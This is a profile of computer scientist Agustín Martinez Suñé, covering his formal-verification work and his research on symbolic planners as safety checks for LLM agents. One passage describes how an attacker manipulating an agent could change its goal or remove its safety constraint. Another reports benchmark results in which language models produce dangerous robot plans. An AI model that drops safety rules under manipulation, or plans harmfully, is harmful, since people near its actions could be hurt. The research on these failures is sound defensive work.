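# Agustín Martinez Suñé: From Formal Methods to AI Safety Research at Oxford

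## Education, research posts and collaborators

Agustín Martinez Suñé is a computer scientist who trained at the University of Buenos Aires and works at the University of Oxford. His field is formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving whether it does. Until 2023 he applied them mainly to distributed systems, software whose parts run on different machines and communicate over a network. In 2024 he moved into AI safety, research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Universities and publishers spell his name in several ways, including Martínez-Suñé and Martinez Sune.

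### What formal verification involves

Martinez Suñé's doctoral thesis, *Análisis automático de propiedades de calidad en sistemas distribuidos basados en servicios* (2023), describes formal methods as ways of analysing software using techniques that have an explanation in logic and mathematics. He wrote that their rigour allows strong guarantees about the results. A proof covers every possible run of a program, not just the ones somebody tested, but it requires a specification, which is a written statement of what counts as correct.

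Take the controller of a lift. The door is open or closed and the cabin is moving or still, which makes four states. The specification is that the door must never be open while the cabin moves. Suppose the controller follows these rules:

- With the door closed and the cabin still, it may open the door or start the cabin.
- With the door open and the cabin still, it may only close the door.
- With the door closed and the cabin moving, it may only stop the cabin.

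Model checking automatically checks a system model's possible runs against a specification. Here the model checker starts from "closed and still", applies every rule that fits, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It reaches three of the four states but never "open and moving", so the controller meets its specification on every run, however long.

Suppose the controller now has a delay. When a passenger presses the door button while the cabin stands still, the controller stores the request and opens the door a second later without a further check. The model needs one more variable, for the stored request. The model checker then finds a bad run, in which the passenger presses the button, the cabin starts and the door opens, and prints it as a counterexample. An engineer can see from this run which check is missing. Ordinary testing could miss the fault for years, because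 it appears only if the cabin starts during that one second.

Engineers often write such specifications in a temporal logic, a logic for statements about how a system behaves over time. The standard form is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, a paper that Martinez Suñé co-wrote at Oxford, build its formulas from atomic propositions (plain facts such as "the door is open"), the words "not" and "and", and two operators about time, X for "next" and U for "until". "Eventually" and "always" then follow by definition. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates *true* U φ, and G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F¬φ: it is never the case that φ fails. The lift's requirement becomes

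G ¬(open ∧ moving).

A controller that keeps the door shut for ever satisfies this formula. A usable lift needs a second requirement, G (call → F open), which means that whenever somebody calls the lift, the door eventually opens. You can't establish a violation from a finite part of a run, because the door might still open later. But in a model with finitely many states, if a violation is possible, there is a loop of states that the lift can repeat for ever while the call stays unanswered. The model checker therefore looks for such loops as well as for bad states.

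The main practical difficulty is the number of states. Each two-valued variable doubles it, so thirty of them allow more than a billion combinations. The proof also applies only to the model. If the real door has a worn latch that the model leaves out, the passenger is still in danger even though the theorem is true.

### Doctorate in Buenos Aires

Martinez Suñé earned his doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires in 2023. His thesis title translates as "Automatic analysis of quality properties in service-based distributed systems". Carlos Gustavo Lopez Pombo supervised the thesis, and Juan Pablo Galeotti was his study adviser. He did the work at LaFHIS, the university's laboratory for the foundations and tools of software engineering. He must have finished the thesis in November or December 2023, since he lists a preprint from that November among his publications in it.

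His thesis was about quality of service, the measurable attributes of a service such as its response time, cost or memory use. He had outlined this research three years earlier in *Formalisation and analysis of quantitative attributes of distributed systems* (2020), a paper for the doctoral symposium of a large software engineering conference. He proposed developing formal languages and tools to describe and analyse such attributes. In the thesis, he thanked the Argentine state's public policies for giving him access to higher education and letting him train as a researcher.

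Lopez Pombo co-wrote every joint paper that Martinez Suñé listed from his doctoral years. The two published together at the COORDINATION conference in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 Elias Keis and Alexander Knapp joined them for a paper on choosing between services when some requirements are preferences rather than strict conditions.

The third regular partner was Emilio Tuosto of the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy. *A Dynamic Temporal Logic for Quality of Service in Choreographic Models* (Lopez Pombo, Martinez Suñé and Tuosto, 2023) won the best paper award at that year's ICTAC, a conference on theoretical computing. By then Lopez Pombo was at the National University of Río Negro as well as the Buenos Aires computing institute. *MoCheQoS* (Lopez Pombo, Martinez Suñé and Tuosto, 2023) describes a verification tool that the three released in November 2023. They last revised the paper in July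 2024. Martinez Suñé was in London on his AI safety fellowship by that time, so the collaboration overlapped with his new work by at least some weeks. In his thesis he thanked an "Emilio", almost certainly Tuosto, for his discipline and dedication and for helping him begin presenting his work internationally.

### Engineer at Nethermind

His one job in industry was at Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company. He writes on his Oxford staff page, *Agustin Martinez Sune*, that he was a formal verification engineer there and co-developed Horus, a tool for checking smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

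He gives no dates for the job, but the software's history suggests that he did it before finishing his thesis, although the order in which he describes his career could suggest that it came afterwards. According to Ecosyste.ms' *horus-checker*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, Nethermind created the public code repository in May 2022 and last changed it in March 2023. The earlier dating assumes that he worked on Horus while the company was actively developing it.

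### The 2024 PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research initiative that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Its original idea was that fields which study intelligent behaviour in nature, such as biology or the social sciences, can offer insights into the risks of AI. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers, typically with a doctorate or close to one, with mentors who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The 2024 fellows had varied backgrounds. Martinez Suñé specialised in verifying distributed software, and the twelve fellows listed in PIBBSS's retrospective on that year also include a mathematics professor from Toronto, a former biomedical researcher and a journalist.

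The 2024 fellowship ran from June to September. The fellows began with a retreat, then spent three months at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers, and reported on their progress at set points. The programme ended with an online symposium. PIBBSS had usually held a closing retreat in earlier years but cut it for lack of money. Martinez Suñé later wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects directly, that the fellowship paid him 4,000 US dollars a month for three months, from early June to early September.

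He used the time to combine language models with symbolic planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal in an explicitly described world. On 11 September he presented the work at the symposium in a half-hour talk, which PIBBSS (2024) announced as "Are Neuro-Symbolic Approaches the Path to Safe LLM-Based Agents?" "Neuro-symbolic" here means combining neural networks with explicit logical rules.

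Through the fellowship he also began working with Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, a PIBBSS board member and one of the programme's mentors. The two are listed as the team on the Manifund proposal, which continued the summer's project. Tan co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper for an approach that seeks quantitative safety guarantees from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Martinez Suñé already had the kind of training this approach uses.

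PIBBSS counts him among its successes. In its retrospective, it wrote that he had been offered a postdoctoral post at "a world-class university" and had begun to set up a scholarship programme in Argentina, both "as a direct result of the Fellowship". In the appendix, it described the offer as "informal". PIBBSS organised the fellowship, and it published this assessment alongside an invitation to apply for the next round and an appeal to funders. It does not explain how the fellowship led to these outcomes. On his Oxford staff page, Martinez Suñé writes that the experience led him to focus on the intersection of formal verification and AI safety, which supports part of PIBBSS's account, but he does not say there how he got the job.

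### The question he set himself

His interest in the field may well be older than the summer in London. *Agustín Martinez Suñé*, the homepage he kept at the Buenos Aires laboratory and no longer updates, belongs to the period after the doctorate. The latest paper on it is from 2023, and he does not mention PIBBSS. He was, he wrote, "currently transitioning to a career in AI safety and AI risk reduction", and he gave the main question behind his research:

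> what role can formal verification techniques play in the field of AI safety?

By April 2025 he had reworded the question on his Manifund profile, agusmartinez92, to "How can formal verification techniques play a transformative role in ensuring AI safety?" The new wording takes a large role as the aim, while the earlier version left open the possibility that the role is small. On the Oxford page he describes the goal as AI systems that people can rigorously analyse and certify, achieved by combining formal methods with machine learning.

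### Research associate at Oxford

In the Manifund proposal, Martinez Suñé wrote that he would "soon begin" a postdoctoral position at Oxford under Alessandro Abate, but he gave no date. The project had begun receiving donations by about February 2025, so he wrote this by then and most likely started the position during 2025. A December 2025 copy of his personal website describes him as a postdoctoral research associate. The university listed him as a research associate in April 2026, and he gave Oxford as his affiliation on the paper with Abate and Contro in May.

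Abate leads the Oxford Control and Verification group, OXCAV, in the Department of Computer Science. The group studies how to verify and control complex systems that change over time, using models derived from first principles or learnt from data. It had worked on both formal verification and AI safety before Martinez Suñé arrived. In 2024 Abate and two colleagues won a prize for the repeatability of Fossil 2.0, a tool that automatically constructs mathematical certificates for the behaviour of dynamical models. At a machine learning workshop the same year, the group presented a paper that used games to model safety evaluations of AI systems.

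At Oxford his collaborators changed almost completely. His co-authors on the 2026 paper are Abate and three researchers at the University of Birmingham: Daniel Contro, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy. The paper covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and how to prove that what the program has learnt meets an LTL specification. ARIA, a British government research agency, has since taken over funding his language-agent project and related work on reinforcement learning.

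### The AISAR scholarships

Martinez Suñé remains connected to Buenos Aires through AISAR, a scholarship programme for AI safety research that he organises with Iván Arcuschin. Arcuschin writes in *Iván Arcuschin* that he also earned a computer science doctorate from the same university and then did a training programme in alignment research. But Arcuschin specialises in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings.

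The scholarships are for advanced students, who work in person and part-time on a research project. According to BAISH's *Our Programs*, scholars work twenty hours a week for six months and receive a stipend of $600 a month and a computing budget. Topics include interpretability, AI model evaluation and oversight methods, so scholars do not need to share Martinez Suñé's interest in formal proof.

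Six scholars took part in the programme's first edition, in the second half of 2025, and the organisers plan to take fifteen in the next, according to the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), a volunteer-run group founded in 2024. BAISH names Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as the programme's supporter. At 600 dollars a month, six months of stipends come to 21,600 dollars for six people and 54,000 for fifteen.

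BAISH says its community started AISAR, while PIBBSS traces the programme to the London fellowship. Both can be true, since Martinez Suñé could have formed the plan in London and found the people for it at home. One of the scholars, Eitan Sprejer, now helps lead BAISH. According to BAISH's *Our Team*, he has physics degrees from the University of Buenos Aires and has co-authored research accepted at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

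AISAR also runs an online seminar, which Martinez Suñé advertised on a university mailing list in Buenos Aires in two notices from October 2025. The first, *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025), announced a talk on 13 October by Joar Skalse, who had written a prize-winning paper with Abate at Oxford. Skalse's subject was the theory of reward learning, in which a system infers its goal instead of being given a fixed one. The second notice, also titled *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025), announced a talk on 5 November by Nora Ammann of ARIA, who spoke for the agency's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has 70 million dollars to develop a general method for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, each for a narrow domain such as balancing a power grid or designing clinical trials.

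## Verifying distributed services and smart contracts

Many applications rely on services that other companies run. An online shop might call one service to take a payment and another to store the receipt. The services must exchange the right messages in the right order, but the shop's owner also cares how long each call takes and what it costs. Providers set out such terms in service level agreements. According to Lopez Pombo and colleagues, providers usually write these agreements informally, and engineers monitor the running system for violations. Monitoring detects violations only after they happen, and the separate agreements don't cover what several services do together. In his doctoral research, Martinez Suñé looked for ways to check limits on time and cost in advance.

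### Checking and ranking services

In *Automatic Quality-of-Service Evaluation in Service-Oriented Computing*, Martinez Suñé and Lopez Pombo (2019) consider an application that needs a service and a broker program that picks one from a registry. Each service has a provision contract, a formula for the values of time, cost and other attributes that it may deliver. The application has a requirement contract, which gives the values it accepts. A service complies if the application accepts every value that the provision contract allows. A solver checks this by searching for allowed values that the application would reject.

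To save time, the broker simplifies a contract once, when the provider registers it, and afterwards repeats only the compliance check.

This method gives a yes or a no, which is little help when no service in the registry complies fully. In 2020 the two proposed a measure of partial compliance, the inclusion ratio. They treated each contract as a region in a space with one axis per attribute and calculated

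inclusion ratio = volume of (provision ∩ requirement) ÷ volume of provision.

A ratio of 1 means full compliance and 0 means none.

One of their example contracts describes a service that charges more for faster responses. The customer waits either up to 100 time units at a price of 0.1 to 0.3 per second, or 100 to 1,000 units at a price of 0 to 0.1. With two attributes the volumes are areas, 100 × 0.2 = 20 and 900 × 0.1 = 90, which add up to 110. Suppose an application accepts waits of up to 500 and prices of up to 0.2. It accepts 100 × 0.1 = 10 of the first area and 400 × 0.1 = 40 of the second, so the ratio is 50/110, or about 0.45. A rival service with waits of up to 400 and a price of 0.1 to 0.25 has an area of 60. The application accepts 40 of that, so the rival scores about 0.67 and ranks higher.

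These figures are not probabilities, because the ratio gives equal weight to every point in the region. The first service might in practice answer within 100 units nearly every time. The ratio also doesn't show which limit a service breaks, which matters because a customer with little money may prefer a slow service to an expensive one. Martinez Suñé and Lopez Pombo pointed out this second problem, and the 2022 paper with Keis and Knapp dealt with such preferences.

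The calculation gets harder when a contract has many overlapping alternatives. An exact method adds their volumes, subtracts the overlaps between pairs, adds back the overlaps between triples, and so on. With three alternatives in each contract, this takes about 520 volume calculations. The two researchers stopped the sum early. Its partial results fall alternately above and below the true volume, so two successive results give a limit on the error. In some tests the approximation took 4% as long as the exact method. In three trials, each ranking 20 artificial services, the approximate order always matched the exact one. But an error of 5% in each volume can shift the ratio by about 10%, so closely matched services could still be ranked in the wrong order.

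### A logic for message exchanges

The inclusion ratio treats a service as a single block with one contract. But the cost often depends on what happens during an exchange. Fetching ten emails, for example, costs more than fetching one. In their prize-winning 2023 ICTAC paper, Lopez Pombo and colleagues therefore attached a contract to each step of the exchange.

They modelled each participant as a communicating finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and sends or receives one message in every transition. Sent messages join a queue, and the receiver takes them in order. The sender carries on without waiting.

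Their running example is a simplified version of POP, a protocol for fetching email. The client opens with *helo*, and the server replies with *int*, the number of unread emails. The client asks for the next one with *read*, and the server sends its length in *size*. The client sends *retr*, receives the email in *msg* and confirms with *ack*. It can then read another email or send *quit*, which the server answers with *bye*.

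The contracts limit what each participant uses while it is in a given state. The client has four kinds:

| Client's activity | CPU time t | Cost c | Memory m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database insertion, after *int* or *size* | no fixed limit | 0.5t to t if t ≤ 3, otherwise 10 | at most 5 |
| Memory access, just before the email arrives | 1 to 6 | 0 | at most 64 |
| Integrity check, just after the email arrives | at most 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
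| Light work, in all other states | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

The method calculates the totals for a run by combining the contracts of the states along it. It adds up times and costs, and takes the maximum for memory. The contracts leave out the network because application designers don't control it, so a customer with a slow connection could wait much longer than the model predicts.

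The state machines describe the system from each participant's side. A choreography describes the same exchange from outside, as a pattern of messages that can include choices, repetition and parallel parts. The exchange up to the arrival of the first email is

G = C→S: helo; S→C: int; C→S: read; S→C: size; C→S: retr; S→C: msg

where C is the client and S the server.

The paper's logic, QL, combines the two descriptions. It resembles linear temporal logic, but its basic statements are constraints on quantities, and each "until" operator is labelled with a choreography G. The formula Φ₁ U^G Φ₂ holds if the run goes on to complete G, Φ₂ holds then, and Φ₁ holds at every moment before. The abbreviation [G]Φ means that Φ holds whenever a run completes G.

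Suppose a customer wants the first email to cost at most 21 units, and the server's own work is free. The property is [G](c ≤ 21). By the time the email arrives, the client has been in seven states: three of light work, two database insertions, the memory access and the integrity check. The most this can cost is

3 × 0.01 + 2 × 10 + 0 + 0.5 = 20.53

so the property holds. If the customer lowers the limit to 20, it fails. The counterexample is a run in which both insertions take more than three time units, and an engineer can see that faster insertions would solve the problem. As with the lift, the proof covers only the model, so a real database that charges 12 for a slow insertion could still break the limit of 21.

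The paper's own example of a property is more elaborate. It requires that, unless the first three emails cost nothing, the total cost must be at most ten times the CPU time, and memory use at most 5, after any number of further emails.

### Why the search has a bound

Checking is hard because a system can have infinitely many runs and configurations. The client can read any number of further emails, and the message queues have no maximum length. The arithmetic is not the obstacle, because in 1951 the logician Alfred Tarski published a procedure that settles every first-order statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison.

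Lopez Pombo and colleagues proved that QL is semi-decidable. Their procedure lists the runs in order of length and tests each one against the formula. If some finite run satisfies the formula, the procedure eventually finds it; otherwise, it may continue forever. To check that a property always holds, the user searches for a counterexample, which is a run that satisfies the property's negation. If the property does hold, no counterexample exists and the search may never end.

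Bounded model checking deals with this by checking only runs of up to k steps, where the user chooses k. A counterexample proves that the property fails. If the search finds none, no run of up to k steps breaks the property, but a longer one might. In the email example, the shortest complete session that fetches an email has nine messages, which take 18 steps because sending and receiving count separately. With k = 17, the search would find no counterexample even to a very low price limit, because it would never examine a complete session that fetches an email.

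Lopez Pombo and colleagues partly addressed this limitation. For formulas whose choreographies contain no repetition, they proved that any run satisfying the formula has a finite opening part that already satisfies it. A search could stop at the maximum length of that part, but they gave no way to calculate it. They also left open whether the full logic is decidable. The abstract of the longer version, published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in July 2025, lists the bounded model-checking algorithm as a main contribution, where the conference abstract had listed semi-decidability.

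### MoCheQoS

MoCheQoS carries out this search and passes the arithmetic to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true). Lopez Pombo and colleagues tried the tool on two case studies and ran their performance tests on a laptop.

The first adds a login step to the email protocol, so there are three participants: a client, a mail server and an authentication server. The authors took prices from the published terms of Amazon's email service, a mail server sold on Amazon's marketplace and the identity service Ory. The contracts cover 14 attributes, but the combined model has only 34 states. The authors checked four limits on the total cost in US dollars:

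| Limit on total cost | Bound k | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for a session that fetches one email | 26 | under 1 second | holds |
| $1 per email | not given | under 1 second | counterexample |
| $1, plus $1 per email | 100 | 135 seconds | no counterexample found |
| $0.50, plus $0.50 per email | 100 | 137 seconds | no counterexample found |

In the counterexample, the client logs in and fetches nothing. The session still uses resources, so the next two limits include a fixed amount for it. A complete session takes 16 steps plus ten for each email, so a bound of 100 covers at most eight emails.

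The limits were also very loose. In the model, the server and its software cost about ten cents an hour, each login cost a tenth of a cent and each email a hundredth. By a rough calculation, a session with one email costs less than a cent. The case study is good evidence that the contracts can represent real price lists, but it was not a hard test of whether the tool can find expensive mistakes.

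For the second case study, Martinez Suñé and his coauthors used a model that other researchers had extracted automatically from an OCaml program. A user sends a problem to a master process, which divides it into two tasks for a worker. They added a loop so that the user could send more problems, and wrote the contracts by hand. One of their properties required, among other things, that the total price stay within 25 after the first problem, however many more followed. The property was false, but with a bound of 18, enough for one problem, MoCheQoS finished in 6 seconds without finding a counterexample. With a bound of 32, enough for two, it found one in 30 seconds.

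Raising the bound makes the search much slower. For another price limit in the same case study, the search took 1.9 seconds with a bound of 18 and 185 seconds with a bound of 32. Participants can send and receive messages in many different orders, so the number of runs grows exponentially as the loop repeats. The authors hope to group equivalent runs and check only one from each group.

MoCheQoS also doesn't model probabilities, so it can't be used to determine whether an expensive run is common or rare. PRISM, an established model checker for systems with random behavior, can calculate an expected cost, but MoCheQoS accepts more complicated constraints, such as prices that depend on the type of machine a customer rents.

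### Horus

At Nethermind, Martinez Suñé worked on smart contracts, programs that handle money directly, where a flaw can let a thief empty the contract. Nethermind's *HORUS Open-source formal verification tool for all StarkNet developers* puts the cryptocurrency industry's losses from such attacks in 2022 at 3.78 billion dollars. Horus checks contracts for StarkNet, a network that bundles transactions before passing them to the Ethereum blockchain. Nethermind developed the tool with StarkWare, the company behind StarkNet. Martinez Suñé describes it on his Oxford page as the first automated verification tool for StarkNet contracts.

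Horus works on code in Cairo, StarkNet's programming language. The developer adds annotations as comments above a function. A precondition is something that must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition is something that must be true when it returns. The user guide, Nethermind's *Formal verification of StarkNet smart contracts with language annotations*, uses the example of a stack, a list that programs read and change from the top. The function *add* replaces the top two numbers with their sum. Its annotations require that the new top number equal the sum of the old top two and that the rest of the stack stay the same.

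Horus then splits each function into pieces at the points where its execution can branch, and turns each piece into a query for an SMT solver. The solver looks for values that satisfy the precondition but break the postcondition. Horus prints "Verified" if there are none, "False" if the solver finds some and "Unknown" if time runs out. Horus needs no bound on the length of a run, but for some loops the developer must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

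A careless annotation can make the verdict worthless. In one example from the guide, the postcondition requires a function to return 1, but the code returns 0. Horus still prints "Verified" because the precondition is 9 = 10, which is never true, so no case that meets it can violate the postcondition. A precondition that can be true may still be too narrow. If a function requires its input x to be 2, Horus checks it only for that value. The mistake appears when Horus checks a caller that guarantees only that x is greater than 0. Horus marks the caller "False" because x could be 1. Postconditions apply only when a function finishes, so "Verified" does not guarantee that it will.

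Nethermind's *Announcing Horus* introduced the tool as an alpha, an early test version, and Horus never left that stage. The guide says Horus "should not be fully trusted yet" because both it and the solvers may contain bugs. The alpha supports Cairo 0.10.1, and Nethermind said a Cairo 1.0 version was "coming soon". Developers have since moved to the newer language for StarkNet applications. According to *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2025), the older one is still used in StarkNet's own implementation and in core library functions.

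Nethermind appears to have abandoned Horus. Almost two years after the last change to the code, 15 reported issues were still open, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Horus, a formal verification tool for StarkNet smart contracts*. The company's verification team now mainly uses Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. Nethermind's *formal verification* lists five of the team's in-house tools, but not Horus.

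## Symbolic planning for safer language-model agents

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, such as booking a flight or steering a robot. Its developer can forbid an action in the instructions, but nothing forces the model to comply. In his fellowship project, Martinez Suñé moved the choice of actions from the language model to a symbolic planner, which returns only plans that obey the rules in its input. PIBBSS lists the project as "Neuro-symbolic approaches for achieving quantitative safety guarantees for LLM-based agents".

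### From an instruction to a plan

The language model and the planner exchange information in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for describing a planning problem's objects, actions and goals.

Suppose somebody tells a robot in a small factory to take a bottle of solvent from the storeroom to the workshop, but never to carry it through the kitchen. One route to the workshop goes through the kitchen, and the other goes through a corridor and then a yard.

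The language model first translates all this into PDDL. It lists the rooms and doors, puts the robot and the solvent in the storeroom, and sets the goal that the solvent is in the workshop. It also gives each action a precondition, like those in Horus, and an effect. One way to include the safety rule is to put it in the precondition for moving:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
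  :precondition (and (robot-in ?from) (door ?from ?to)
                     (not (and (holding solvent) (= ?to kitchen))))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from))))
```

The robot can go through any door in its current room unless it is holding the solvent and the door leads to the kitchen.

The planner then searches for a state that meets the goal. It starts from the opening state and tries every action that the preconditions allow, as the model checker did with the lift. Without the safety rule, the shortest plan has four actions: pick up the solvent, move to the kitchen, move to the workshop, and put the solvent down. With the rule, the planner finds a five-action plan that goes through the corridor and the yard.

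Now suppose there is no door between the yard and the workshop. The planner reaches 18 different states, finds no more, and reports that no plan exists. The agent has to go back to the user, which is a better outcome than a trip through the kitchen. (Planners for larger problems can't afford to try everything, so they estimate which states are closer to the goal and explore those first.)

Finally, the robot carries out the plan. If it finds the yard door locked, the agent can remove that door from the PDDL description and run the planner again under the same rule.

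### What the planner guarantees

If the planner works correctly, every plan it returns obeys the written constraints when carried out in the written model. A second, much simpler program can confirm this by stepping through the finished plan. Neither program checks whether the constraints and the model are right.

The translation may be wrong. If the language model leaves out the rule about the kitchen, the planner returns the four-action plan, which is correct for the problem it was given. Mistakes can also be subtler, because the user could have meant either of two rules. The PDDL above stops the robot from entering the kitchen with the solvent, but it lets the robot pick up a bottle that is already there and carry it out. The temporal logic formula G ¬(holding solvent ∧ robot in kitchen) forbids that as well, so the bottle would have to stay in the kitchen.

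The model may also be wrong. If a worker has packed the solvent into a toolbox, the robot in the model is holding a toolbox, not solvent, so the planner sends the robot through the kitchen.

Martinez Suñé presented the method on 9 January 2025 in an online seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, as Lummis (2024) had announced the month before in *GS AI Seminar January 2025*. In the talk's abstract, *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents*, he wrote that his experiments demonstrated how the approach ensures safety under severe changes to the input and under adversarial attacks, where planning by a language model falls short. He was more careful in the Manifund proposal, where he called the results preliminary and wrote that they "suggest" this. The more careful wording is the better guide, since he had tested the method only on a small benchmark.

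The method's protection against an attacker depends on who writes the constraint. If the robot's operator writes it once and the language model translates only the task, an attacker who manipulates the model can change the goal but not the constraint. If the model also translates the constraint, the attacker may be able to remove it.

Even without an attacker, language models often mishandle added rules. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a constraint of about one sentence to each of a set of standard planning problems, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The language models either planned directly or translated the problem into a formal language for a solver, and a program checked the resulting plan against a correct PDDL description. The added sentence roughly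 halved performance across four reasoning models and four formal languages.

Some of those failures were probably missing or unusable plans rather than plans that broke a rule, so the result is not an accident rate. But people often give agents safety rules as this kind of extra sentence, and the planner can't correct a bad translation of it.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The project follows a pattern from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Tan Zhi Xuan and Alessandro Abate. The paper proposes that an AI system should come with a safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification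 within the world model.

The robot's PDDL description is a small world model, the rule about the kitchen is the specification, and the planner and a program that checks its plans together serve as the verifier. The position paper aims for something more ambitious, quantitative guarantees such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. In ordinary PDDL every action has one definite outcome, so a plan either obeys the rule or breaks it, and there is no probability to calculate.

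Tan's research is also about planning. At MIT, Tan belonged to groups working on probabilistic computing and computational cognitive science. By 2026 Tan had moved to the National University of Singapore, according to Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2026). Inverse planning means working out people's goals from their actions, by asking which goals would make those actions sensible. A robot that could do this might notice that a written instruction doesn't match the user's goal.

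Andrew Dickson criticized the general approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. The AI threats that worry people most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model needs accurate, current information about the starting conditions, which may be impossible to collect.

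Nora Ammann, another co-author of the position paper, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepted that a guarantee is only as good as its world model but denied that the model must be complete. A model built for one defined use can leave out most details if its assumptions about them are cautious. Where engineers don't know what will happen, the model should allow for every possibility.

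A cautious model of the factory would include the possibility that any closed container holds solvent. The robot would then take every toolbox through the yard, which wastes time but keeps the solvent out of the kitchen. This works if somebody has thought to include containers in the model. Ammann's reply is convincing for the factory, because with five rooms and a short list of objects, an engineer has a fair chance of thinking of most things that matter. Dickson's objection is much stronger for an agent that can browse the internet and send messages to anyone, because nobody can list in advance what its actions might affect.

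### SafePlanBench

After the fellowship, Martinez Suñé and Tan wanted to find out how reliable the PDDL method was. In the Manifund proposal they asked for money to build SafePlanBench, a benchmark of automatically generated planning problems with different sizes and safety constraints. They planned to compare their method with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and with o1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They also wanted to know how safely such models plan on their own, whatever the result for the PDDL method. (The SafePlanBench that appears in *SPOC* (2026), a robotics paper, is another group's work.)

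Most of the money was for running the language models. The researchers estimated about $1,500 for a minimal set of experiments, $5,000 for evaluating standard models and $9,000 for reasoning models. Six donations came to $1,975. In November 2025 Martinez Suñé lowered the funding target because an outside grant had covered the rest.

The researchers wrote in their proposal that the project would fail if they could not carry out a robust and systematic evaluation. Results showing that the method did not improve safety would still be useful, they wrote, and would not count as failure.

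Around mid-2025, Martinez Suñé reported that the problem generator was working. It produced problems in which a robot moves between rooms and picks up or drops objects, much like the factory example. The user could set the number of rooms, objects and constraints. The setting comes from Gripper, a classic test problem for planners.

His early test runs had also given him the idea of classifying safety constraints by computational complexity, a measure of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Researchers in automated planning have already classified many kinds of planning problem this way. He hoped to connect types of safety constraint to these classes, and then to predict how often leading language models would break each type.

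One short rule can make a planning problem much harder. A hospital robot that has to disinfect every ward can easily find a route, even in a huge building, if it may go back through wards it has already cleaned. If it must never re-enter a clean ward, it needs a route that visits every ward exactly once, which is the Hamiltonian path problem. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of this problem quickly as the building grows. The solvent rule, in contrast, just removes some moves from the search.

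The hypothesis is plausible, but complexity can't be the only cause of violations. A language model may break a simple rule because it overlooks the rule or doesn't connect it with the action at hand.

Martinez Suñé closed the project around mid-2026. In his final report, he wrote that an ARIA grant had absorbed it and that its direction had "evolved into a broader research agenda" on formal guarantees for AI systems. SafePlanBench in its original form was "no longer the central focus". The main result he names is the paper on reinforcement learning, and he was extending that work towards the original goal of safety guarantees for LLM agents. He doesn't say that the PDDL method had failed or that the benchmark had technical problems.

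Still, the donations had paid mainly for what he calls "initial experimental evaluations". The project closed without the systematic evaluation, so it had not succeeded by the proposal's own definition. It is still unclear whether the PDDL method is as safe as it appeared in the first experiments.

### What other researchers have found

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how safely language models plan without a symbolic planner. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 robot tasks written in PDDL. In one task, the robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table meets the goal, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer. Each task includes a danger rule hidden from the language model, and a checking program counts how often a plan triggers it. The model is told that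 a child is near the table, but it has to infer the danger.

The researchers ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Several planned almost perfectly and still produced many dangerous plans:

| Model | Tasks with a workable plan | Workable plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | about 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
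| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 48.2% |

They also measured how often a model's plan avoided the danger, whether or not the plan would have worked. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in the share of plans that would work, but only 4.5 points in the share that avoided the danger. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. The researchers tested models available in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

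In these failures, the models often missed the danger itself, particularly when it was social. Breaches of privacy or social norms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, made up 18.4% of the tasks that were easiest to complete safely and 40.0% of the hardest. The kind of complexity that interested Martinez Suñé had little to do with the failures, since a typical DESPITE task takes about five actions and the safe plan needs only one more than the dangerous one.

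DESPITE also contains some indirect evidence about symbolic planning. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks for which ordinary planning software could find a safe plan once it had the danger rule. So a symbolic planner can solve these tasks if somebody writes down the rules, though that partly reflects how they chose the tasks. Writing the rules was harder. A language model drafted them, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

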